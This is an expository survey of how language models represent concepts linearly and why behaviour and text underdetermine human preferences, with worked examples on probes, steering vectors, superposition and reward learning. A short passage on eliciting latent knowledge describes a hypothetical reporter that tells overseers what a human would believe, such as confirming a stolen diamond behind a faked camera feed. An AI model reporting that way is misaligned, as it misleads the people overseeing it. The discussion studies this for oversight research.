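*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear representation".

- **Subspace:** word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by parallel vectors.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's probability.
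- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

The subspace version implies the measurement version. Suppose that for every pair, the difference between the two unembeddings is a positive multiple of one vector γ. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of one word over its partner are then γ·f(x) times a positive factor that can vary between pairs.

A trained probe may find a direction other than γ. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could improve its score by also detecting French. The direction γ would not include this clue, because it comes only from the word pairs.

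Intervening on a concept requires a second vector, the steering vector λ. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as language and gender can. A concept's λ must have a positive dot product with that concept's γ and a zero dot product with the γ of every concept causally separable from it. The following vectors satisfy this for honesty and kindness, assuming the two are causally separable.

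| | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering direction λ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Reading direction γ | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |

The two steering directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the two reading directions have one of −0.6. Someone who compared steering vectors would therefore think honesty and kindness were aligned, while someone who compared probes would think they were opposed. Adding the reading direction for honesty to an embedding raises the honesty score by 1.56 but also lowers the kindness score by 0.94, so it is the wrong vector for changing honesty alone.

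*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why this can happen. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A, we also have to multiply steering vectors by A, but probe weights by the inverse of A's transpose. Steering vectors and probe weights are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Yao et al. conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is several related claims, and that evidence for one need not support another.

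Park and colleagues try to match each concept's reading direction to its steering direction by changing how we measure angles. Under their "causal inner product", the two directions correspond, and causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate this inner product from the covariance of the unembeddings, but say they have no principle for choosing among the many inner products that would qualify.

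The evidence for their choice has weakened since. Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with many dimensions. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages. Across 17 models and 4 language pairs, they could not distinguish its effect from that of spectral regularisation alone, a generic adjustment with no causal structure.

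### When word pairs become parallel

Park and colleagues prove what follows if word pairs differ by parallel vectors. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why word pairs would differ in this way.

In their model of text, every concept has two values. Each possible next token fixes the value of every concept, while the text so far settles some concepts and leaves others open. Take two tokens that differ only in concept i, with unembeddings g₁ and g₀. The first theorem assumes that in every context x that leaves i open,

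(g₁ − g₀)·f(x) = ln [p(i = 1) / p(i = 0)].

The right side doesn't depend on the other concepts or on the context, so every pair's difference has the same dot product with each of these embeddings. The differences are therefore identical, except for any part perpendicular to all of them. "King" and "queen" would then differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman" within the space the embeddings span.

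This log-odds matching is natural if the concepts are independent, but values usually aren't. Suppose half the characters in a collection of stories are kind, and 80% of the kind characters and 40% of the unkind ones are honest. Imagine a word for each of the four combinations, and a context that reveals neither trait.

| Pair of words | Probabilities | Log-odds of honest |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and honest, kind and dishonest | 40%, 10% | 1.39 |
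| Unkind and honest, unkind and dishonest | 20%, 30% | −0.41 |

The theorem requires both log-odds to be 0.41, the value for all characters together. But the two differences have dot products of opposite sign with the same embedding, so they can't point in the same direction. A model that predicts these stories correctly therefore has no single honesty direction of the kind the theorem describes.

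Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result for concepts that depend on one another. If a concept has direct links to n others, its differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, again ignoring a part that the theorem does not control. If honesty were linked only to kindness, the limit would be two dimensions. With links to ten other traits, it would be 1,024, which is more than the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, so the theorem would not restrict honesty's differences in that model.

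Even independence is not quite enough, although the paper treats it as sufficient. Once a story has established that a character is kind, both words for unkind characters have a true probability of zero. Their true ratio is then undefined, so accurate prediction doesn't determine the model's ratio, but the theorem assumes it has a particular value. Nielsen and colleagues' construction, in which models differed only on implausible words, also relies on this lack of constraint.

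### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues' second explanation doesn't require independence. It concerns gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes that lower the loss.

They analyse a simplified part of the training problem with only two contexts. One settles the concept as 1 and has embedding f₁, and the other settles it as 0 and has embedding f₀. For a pair of words whose unembeddings differ by Δ, the loss is

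exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

Gradient descent changes Δ while the embeddings stay fixed. The loss can always fall further, so Δ grows without limit, but its direction converges to the one that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the embeddings, so the differences for all the pairs become parallel.

For example, let f₁ be (1, 0) and f₀ be (0, 1). Suppose one pair's difference starts at (2, 0) and another's starts at right angles to it, at (0, 2). After 10,000 steps of size 0.1, both differences are close to (6.9, −6.9).

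A further theorem covers the case where the embeddings are trained too. If all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long, the word differences also become parallel to f₁ − f₀, the difference between the contexts. Reading and steering directions would then be the same without any special inner product.

The proof's simplifications matter here. It gives each context its own vector that training can move freely, whereas a transformer computes all its embeddings with the same weights. It also covers only contexts that make one word of each pair impossible. Grammar roughly meets this condition, since "they" is hardly ever followed by "walks". But "The guard spoke to the prisoner" can continue with either "kindly" or "cruelly" after almost any earlier text.

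When both words are possible, Δ stops growing once it matches their odds. If a context makes honesty 80% likely, growth stops when Δ·f(x) reaches ln 4, or 1.39. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises a more general result by Thrampoulidis (2024) for linear models with fixed embeddings. Gradient descent fits the log-odds among tokens that can follow a context, and only the separation between those tokens and the rest keeps growing. Gradient descent therefore explains linear grammar better than it explains linear values, for which the correlations in the log-odds still matter.

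Jiang and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging than their theorems. They trained models on three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, and the differences for each concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. But every conditional probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dependencies were fairly mild, and weaker than the link between honesty and kindness in the example above.

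They also tested LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the same 27 word-pair contrasts that Liu and colleagues used to test the log-posterior theorem. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, though much less closely than in the simulations.

### Common and useful directions

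These explanations treat all concepts alike, but a model with limited room has to leave some out. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026), next-token training gives priority to directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. The result assumes that the set of possible directions is fixed in advance and the model has to pass them through a bottleneck with few dimensions. If the directions are perpendicular, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

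The table applies this rule to four distinctions, using invented numbers. Commonness is the number of positions where the distinction matters, and usefulness is how much knowing it lowers the loss at each of those positions.

| Distinction | Positions per million tokens | Loss saved at each | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural | 100,000 | 0.40 | 40,000 |
| Approval or condemnation | 20,000 | 0.30 | 6,000 |
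| Polite or blunt | 50,000 | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| Lying or misleading with a true statement | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |

With these numbers, politeness is more common than approval but has a lower priority because it changes the next word less. The distinction between lying and misleading helps prediction the most where it matters, but it is so rare that it would have to become 500 times more common to have the same priority as politeness. A model with room for only three of the four directions would leave this distinction out, although a moral philosopher might consider it the most important.

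How much a bottleneck limits a model depends on what the model has to predict. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a softmax model with two coordinates can give the most likely next token almost exactly the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The limit Saunshi and colleagues described applies to matching the whole distribution. *Lost in Backpropagation* also cautions that a model that can express a prediction won't necessarily learn it easily.

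When directions are correlated, we can no longer rank named concepts by multiplying how common each one is by how useful it is. Suppose that approval and politeness each have the value +1 or −1, that both values are equally common, and that the two concepts agree in 80% of texts. Suppose also that they are equally useful and that the model has room for only one direction. Their sum has a variance of 3.2 and their difference has a variance of 0.8, so the model loses least by keeping the sum. This direction is a mixture of approval and politeness, which we might call "warmth".

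A probe trained to detect approval is 90% accurate, because the sum gives the right answer whenever approval and politeness agree and half the time when they don't. A probe for politeness uses the same direction and is just as accurate. The two results would look like evidence for two concepts, even though the model has kept only one combination of them.

If the model had room for both directions, we could describe the same plane as approval and politeness, or as warmth and the difference between approval and politeness. Neither description predicts text better, so training can't favour one. The general version of the theorem therefore selects a subspace that stays the same whichever features we use to describe it. The subspace is "whitened", which means the theory first rescales the space to account for how much the features vary and how they correlate. The theorem can predict that approval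 will be readable from the subspace, but not that approval will have its own direction.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports tests on synthetic data, purpose-trained transformers and pretrained language models. In all three, the directions selected using the theory were the most linearly readable. They were also the best directions for steering, but only in the controlled settings. For pretrained language models, the result is therefore stronger evidence about what probes can read than about what drives behaviour.

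### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, directly measured how common factual relations are in pretraining data, such as the relation between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from a middle-layer vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector so that the model would name a different instrument, and measured how often this worked.

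The success rate correlated strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82). It correlated less with how often either appeared at all (0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects). Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's or 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

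A model can learn a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. A failed linear test for a rare moral distinction would therefore be weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

These thresholds are very low compared with the size of the training data. OLMo-7B was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances is one in 2 billion tokens. Plenty of moral vocabulary would meet them. But Merullo and colleagues left out relations that aren't factual, because they are harder to count. For values, it isn't obvious what to count. Writers who describe torture rarely add that it is wrong, since they expect readers to know, so counting how often "torture" and "wrong" appear together would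 understate the evidence in the text that people consider torture wrong. The study also only observed correlations, and didn't change the training data to test whether a linear map would appear.

### How many features fit

A network can store more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many it can store linearly. They distinguish linear accessibility from linear representation, though people often treat the two as the same. Linear representation means that the internal vector is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

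The difficulty for a linear readout is interference. If feature j has vector aⱼ and strength zⱼ, the probe bᵢ for feature i returns

Σ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ),

so it responds to every active feature whose vector overlaps with it. If 50 features are active at full strength and we want an error below 0.5, it is enough to keep each overlap below 0.01. With enough coordinates, even randomly chosen vectors are close enough to perpendicular to achieve this.

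With m features and at most k active at once, a linear readout needs about k² log m coordinates. Garg and colleagues prove that this many is enough and that no arrangement can work with far fewer. With a nonlinear readout, k log(m/k) coordinates suffice. The table leaves out the constants in these formulas, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how many coordinates a real model needs.

| Total features | Active at once | Nonlinear readout | Linear readout |
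|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 180 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 920 | 138,000 |

Multiplying the total number of features by a thousand raises the number of dimensions needed to read them linearly by half, while multiplying the number of active features by ten raises it a hundredfold. A model may therefore have room for a very large vocabulary of moral concepts, provided that each text involves few of them. A sentence about a stolen wallet probably involves only a few. A long argument between five relatives about a will involves loyalty, greed, fairness, grief and several hidden motives, so a probe that works on the sentence may fail on the argument.

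How common a feature is also affects how early researchers find it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if vectors are sparse sums of fixed features, a small dictionary recovers the most common features and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with about 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries.

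If this holds for values, a small dictionary might have an entry for praise but none for the difference between lying and misleading, even if the model stores both. No dictionary of any size can separate two features that always occur together in the data.

### Days of the week and the colour of a stone

The best-known counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis are cyclical concepts. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154° apart, so no single vector represents "one day later". But a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" would work perfectly. The measurement version of the hypothesis therefore holds for each day, even though the subspace version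 fails for the step between days.

Yao and colleagues point out that the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so a broader definition of linearity could include it. Other counterexamples are harder to include. For instance, Csordás and colleagues found that a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, stored a token's position in a pattern of concentric layers.

Some values might also be nonlinear because they lie between two extremes. Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness. If a model represented boldness along a straight line, courageous acts would be in the middle, and no single threshold would separate them from both extremes. Whether the same vectors looked linear would therefore depend on whether someone labelled the acts by boldness or by courage.

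How a concept is labelled can affect whether it appears linear. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model trained only on records of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

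The two kinds of label contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Stone is "mine" | Stone is "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | White |
| White | White | Black |

But a weighted sum of "mine" and "Black to move" can give the right colour in at most three of the four cases. If a dataset contained only positions with Black to move, "mine" would always mean "black", and the colour probe would work almost perfectly on the same model. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about linearity to specify both the feature and the dataset.

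Values pose the same problem, because people often judge what is good from somebody's point of view. In the story about Linda and David, who want the same job, a model might track whether an event helps whoever is speaking. A researcher who labels events by whether they help Linda would then find a strong signal when she speaks and a reversed one when David speaks. Across the whole story, a probe trained on those labels might do no better than chance, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent anyone's interests.

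The opposite mistake is to try many labels and report only the one that works. Suppose a probe for "fair" fails on labels from a panel of raters but succeeds on labels from the writer of each text. If a paper reports only the success, readers won't learn that the probe predicts the writers' judgements but not the raters'.

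## Why behaviour and text do not settle what a person wants

Theorems about recovering hidden factors assume that a definite factor, such as a writer's aim, lies behind the text. Preferences raise a more basic problem because several accounts of what a person wants can imply exactly the same behaviour. In that case, even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not determine which account is right.

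### A diner who always orders soup

A diner goes to the same café every day and always orders soup instead of salad. The obvious explanation is that the diner likes soup and chooses sensibly, but the diner could also hate soup and reliably pick the worst option, or have no preference and order soup out of habit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes each account of a person's behaviour as a pair (p, R), made up of a planner and a reward function. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in each situation. All the person's rationality, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

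| Account | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Orders soup whatever the rewards are |

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

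Watching the diner for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes we know what the diner would do in every situation. If the diner switches to salad on hot days, the rational account gives salad a reward of 1 on those days, the perverse account gives it −1, and the habit account includes a habit of choosing salad on those days.

The result depends on knowing nothing about the planner. If we assumed that the diner was rational, only the first account would remain possible. But people make systematic mistakes, so we have to specify which ones. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

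A waiter who assumes nothing about the planner must choose between two dishes for the diner. If one dish is worth 1 and the other −1, bringing the wrong one means a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever an agent does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

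### Why simplicity does not pick the right account

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Applying p to R gives the policy π, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The three accounts in the table come close to this limit, because each is the policy plus a few lines of code. If the shortest program for the diner's whole policy were a million bits long, the habit account might be a few hundred bits longer, and no account could be much shorter.

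Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also cannot settle whether they want a thing or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair of planner and reward function, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is considerably more complex than the three in the table. They argue that it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice, and that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. This conjecture is easier to doubt, because a person's real wants and biases help cause their behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them. Even then, the correct account would only be as simple as the others, so we still couldn't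 identify it by its simplicity.

A language model can predict the diner's orders from the policy alone. Its loss on those orders is the same whichever account is true, so minimising that loss does not favour one account over another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which cannot be derived from observation.

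### When we know how the person decides

Some ambiguity remains even if we know the planner and have unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains for several kinds of data. In its setting, each step from one state to the next earns a reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fraction γ.

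For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose the diner has to queue for the soup.

| Step | Reward, account A | Reward, account B |
|---|---|---|
| Join the queue | −1 | 2.6 |
| Get soup | 10 | 6 |
| Leave the queue without soup | 0 | −4 |

Queueing for soup is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in account A and 2.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 8 in account B. Joining the queue and then leaving is worth −1 in both. The accounts therefore imply the same behaviour, even though the diner dislikes queueing in A and enjoys it in B. Account B is account A after potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ can be almost any function of the state. Here Φ is 4 in the queue and 0 everywhere else.

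The next table shows what different kinds of data leave undetermined. "Random errors" here are errors that become rarer, by a known formula, the worse they are for the person making them.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices without errors | Everything except which actions are best |
| Choices with random errors | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among chance outcomes |
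| Comparisons without errors | At least the overall scale of the rewards |
| Comparisons with random errors | Only the rewards for impossible events |

The rows on comparisons assume that people can compare any two sequences of events, including single steps. Comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them, because the error rate depends on the strength of the preference. If the diner chooses soup over salad 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1 on the standard scale, and if the figure is 95%, the difference is 3. Someone who never made errors would choose soup every time in both cases. But the error rate gives the right difference only if the formula for the errors is right, and Skalse and colleagues say that human choices rarely fit such formulas perfectly.

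Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how we use the rewards. Potential shaping is harmless if we only want to act on the diner's behalf, because it never changes which actions are best. Ambiguity about how reward is divided among chance outcomes can do more harm. Suppose the soup of the day is equally likely to be tomato or fish, and the diner orders before finding out which. Rewards of 5 for each soup imply the same orders as 10 for tomato and 0 for fish. If the café then serves only fish, the expected reward from ordering the soup stays at 5 under the first assignment but falls to 0 under the second.

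*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing people in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. But it also points out that we can always reproduce a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that we have found the right rewards.

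Intervening can help too. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from distorted experience. For example, suppose a café's soup is good on 20% of days, and a diner recognises good soup 90% of the time but mistakes bad soup for good 40% of the time. Half the bowls seem good to this diner, who therefore orders exactly like an unbiased diner at a café where half the bowls are good. The paper proves that nobody who sees only the orders can tell the two diners apart if both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule.

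If the diner instead has a strong confirmation bias, reinterpreting bad bowls as good because of earlier good ones, a long run of bad soup can reveal it, because the diner will keep ordering after an unbiased one would have given up. The test can fail when the bias is fixed. For example, a diner who sometimes overlooks good soup but never mistakes bad soup for good will react to the bad bowls just as an unbiased diner does. Pretraining is also passive, so a model can learn from such tests only if somebody wrote about them.

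The human ratings that developers use in post-training have similar problems. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds that a rater prefers one reply as attention × (difference in reward) + default tendency. If the rater prefers reply A to reply B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. The rater might pay full attention, find A better by 1 and have no default tendency. Or they might pay full attention and find B better by 1, but have a default tendency of 2 towards A, perhaps because it is longer. They might also pay no attention and have a default tendency of 1 towards A.

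### What people write about their wants

Text contains much more than a record of choices. People also write "I love this soup", "I should have had the salad" and "I only order it because my father did". Such remarks seem to be the evidence we need to tell the three accounts of the diner apart.

Strictly speaking, what people write does not settle what they want, because writing is also behaviour. Someone who hates soup could write "I love soup" if their planner, the process that turns wants into actions, worked against their wants. We rule this out by assuming that people usually write what they believe unless they have a reason not to. This is very reasonable, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They note that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people share such assumptions.

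A language model can learn these assumptions as facts about writers. Novels, biographies and advice columns constantly explain behaviour by motives, so a model that predicts them well has to learn which explanations people find plausible. For example, it would learn that novelists don't explain a character's choice of lunch by saying she always tries to pick the worst dish. Text can therefore narrow the possible explanations to the ones people take seriously, which is a large improvement on behaviour alone. But the model learns which explanation people would give, and people can be wrong about each other's motives.

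Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text requires this kind of inference. In his simplified picture, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The model is trained only on the utterances. To continue a text coherently, it has to infer what else a writer with these beliefs and desires would say. He also argues that current models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of these states, and that the inferred states affect what the models write next.

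Andreas trained a small recurrent network on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets. Each article had one author, who was never identified to the network. A linear readout of the network's internal state still identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type of author, it wrote propositions from that type's set 89% of the time.

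In this encyclopedia, everyone writes what they believe. If some authors believed the second set but wrote only statements from the first because an employer demanded it, no readout could identify them, just as none could find David's perfectly hidden aim. Andreas acknowledges that models may learn the wrong hidden states, partly because the data may not be enough to identify the right ones.

His definition of a desire has a similar gap. He suggests that a desire is a part of an agent's state that is independent of its observations but has high mutual information with its actions. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one variable by observing another, and it does not change if we reverse the sign of either. A love of soup and a hatred of soup could therefore have the same mutual information with what a person orders.

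Newer experiments confirm that models infer expressed and implied motives. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) gave models messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. Both versions ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause revealed the intent. Linear probes identified the intent with 99% accuracy in two base models, on phrasings absent from the probes' training data. In tuned models, the probes also identified intent that was only implied ("it's a birthday present for my mom") with 87–95% accuracy, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. However, Kwon wrote the messages to express the labelled intent, so the experiments include no one who asks for criticism while hoping for praise.

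To infer what people want, a model also has to track what they believe, since someone may order soup only because they think the salad has run out. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that larger models in the Olmo2 family did better on questions about characters with false beliefs. This ability helps with inferring beliefs, but goals are still unknown. When the agent is itself a language model, both its beliefs and its goals are in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that this leaves any attribution of beliefs or goals very underdetermined.

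Text and behaviour may work best together. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone, as long as each rules out something the other does not. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses this idea to teach robots from demonstrations and verbal instructions, and describes language alone as too ambiguous to be a reliable guide to intent.

### A sincere guest, a flatterer and a self-deceiver

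Three dinner guests each write to their host that the soup was wonderful. The first guest liked it, so the usual assumption that people are honest gives the right answer about her.

The second guest disliked the soup and wants the host's favour. Text can help if he also tells a friend that the soup was awful. A model that has read many such pairs of messages can learn how often guests flatter. If 70% of guests like the soup, and 90% of those guests and 60% of the others praise it, then praise raises the probability that a guest liked it from 70% to 78%. No one can make a better estimate without further clues. Even the 60% figure assumes that guests are honest with their friends, but a guest might be flattering a friend who dislikes the host.

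Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where flattery is even harder to detect. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently. She stays in, perhaps because she wants money and thinks the odds favour her, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her reward function under one explanation is exactly the negative of her reward function under the other.

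We might find out by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, or by looking inside her head to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that looking inside works only if we know what the parts of her reasoning mean. Probing a language model does not give us this access to Alice, because the probe measures the model's state, and the model has only processed text about her.

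The third guest sincerely believes that he loves simple food, and says so in his diary. But he eats soup only in front of people who admire modest tastes. One friend might write that he really wants admiration, and another that he does love simple food but gives in to temptation when alone. Both explanations fit everything he does and writes, and he isn't knowingly hiding a motive that he could confess to settle the matter.

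His own opinion does not settle the question either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which question order affected the values people reported. A model can learn that readers would offer both explanations, and perhaps how popular each would be. To choose between them, someone has to decide what counts as wanting something.

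People with no preference at all present a similar difficulty. The diner with the soup habit, if asked which dish is better, will probably say "soup, I suppose". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from reports of stable preferences to answers given without any preference. A probe trained on answers of the latter kind could predict them well without detecting anything the raters wanted.

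### What is true and what a person would say

Even when a question has a clear factual answer, a readout trained on human answers can learn to report the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train the reporter on cases easy enough for people to answer correctly.

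Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training because they give the same answers in every easy case. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake image, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

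Preferring the simpler reporter does not reliably solve this. The direct translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the human simulator's length depends on how people think about the world. If the predictor represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, translating that into "the diamond is there" may take more code than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues present this as a possible worst case. Mistakes in the human answers also favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

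The same can happen to a probe for good conduct. Suppose annotators label 1,000 stories and in 20 of them miss a clue that the model picks up, such as a sign that a kind remark is flattery. A probe that reads whether the conduct was good, given everything the model has inferred, matches 98% of the labels, while one that reads what annotators would call good matches all of them, so training favours the second probe. If the annotators miss nothing, both probes match the labels equally well.

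We have more reason to expect the readout of human opinion in a language model than in the diamond's guard. The guard's predictor can forecast video without modelling human opinion, but a language model predicts what people write, including their judgements of people's conduct, so information about what people would say is useful throughout its training.

It is also less clear what the direct translator should report about values than about the diamond, which is either in the vault or not. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. For judgments of conduct, the alternative to the annotators' verdict could be the verdict they would reach if they noticed everything, the verdict of the people affected, or a moral truth independent of anyone's verdict. Researchers could test a probe on stories with clues that most annotators miss and experts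 catch. Agreement with the experts would show that the probe doesn't simply track the annotators' opinion, but it might still track the experts' opinion.

### Whose approval a direction tracks

Annotators also disagree with one another, and only some of the disagreement comes from mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI replies are subjective and depend on context. Sorting people into groups removes only some of the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and represents their preferences with several reward functions instead of one.

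Researchers often reduce such disagreements to a single label by majority vote, so a two-to-one split among three annotators produces the same label as unanimous agreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that this presents a value judgement as a fact and makes models overconfident about the most disputed cases. Its evidence comes from one dataset of hateful and offensive posts, and it acknowledges that a dissenting annotator may simply have misread the post.

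Pooling different people's comparisons can even reverse the ranking that their interests support. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of students who ask an assistant about paying for college. A minority with low incomes care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Suppose this minority is 20% of students, and a reply that mentions the grants is worth 10 points to each of them and 0 to everyone else. A reply that leaves the grants out is worth 0 to the minority and 1 to everyone else. The first reply is worth 2 points on average and the second 0.8, but the second wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons would therefore score the second reply higher.

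Pretraining pools people's views in proportion to how much they write. For example, two equally large groups might disagree about whether an equal split of a bonus is fair. One group calls it fair 20% of the time and the other 80%, but the first writes nine times as much. Without clues about the writer, a well-trained model gives "fair" a probability of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, although a poll of both groups would give 50%. People who write nothing have no weight. If a single direction tracked fairness across the whole corpus in this way, it would represent an average of writers' views that may match nobody's view.

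A model usually has clues about the writer, though, and using them lowers its loss. Andreas argues that we should not expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole, only beliefs for each agent it models in context. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly maintains that a base model has no authentic voice of its own. In an experiment Andreas describes, a model truthfully answered about 58% of a set of misleading questions when the prompt described a careful professor, and fewer than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

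Researchers could check whether a fairness direction tracks the current writer's view by attributing the same description of the bonus to a writer from each group and seeing whether the score changes. If it stays the same, they would need separate labels from each group to find out whose view the direction matches, because majority labels would hide the difference between the groups' views.

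## What probes find before and after post-training

If pretraining makes a value linearly readable, a linear probe should be able to read it from a base model. Researchers have reported accuracies above 90% for probes of values and preferences, but mostly in post-trained models, and some of the highest numbers came from testing errors.

### How to read a probe's accuracy

Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 stories as kind or cruel with 85% accuracy. If 800 of the stories are kind, labeling every story "kind" would be 80% accurate, so the probe is only five points above this majority-class baseline. When the task is to identify which of two replies a person preferred, the baseline is 50%.

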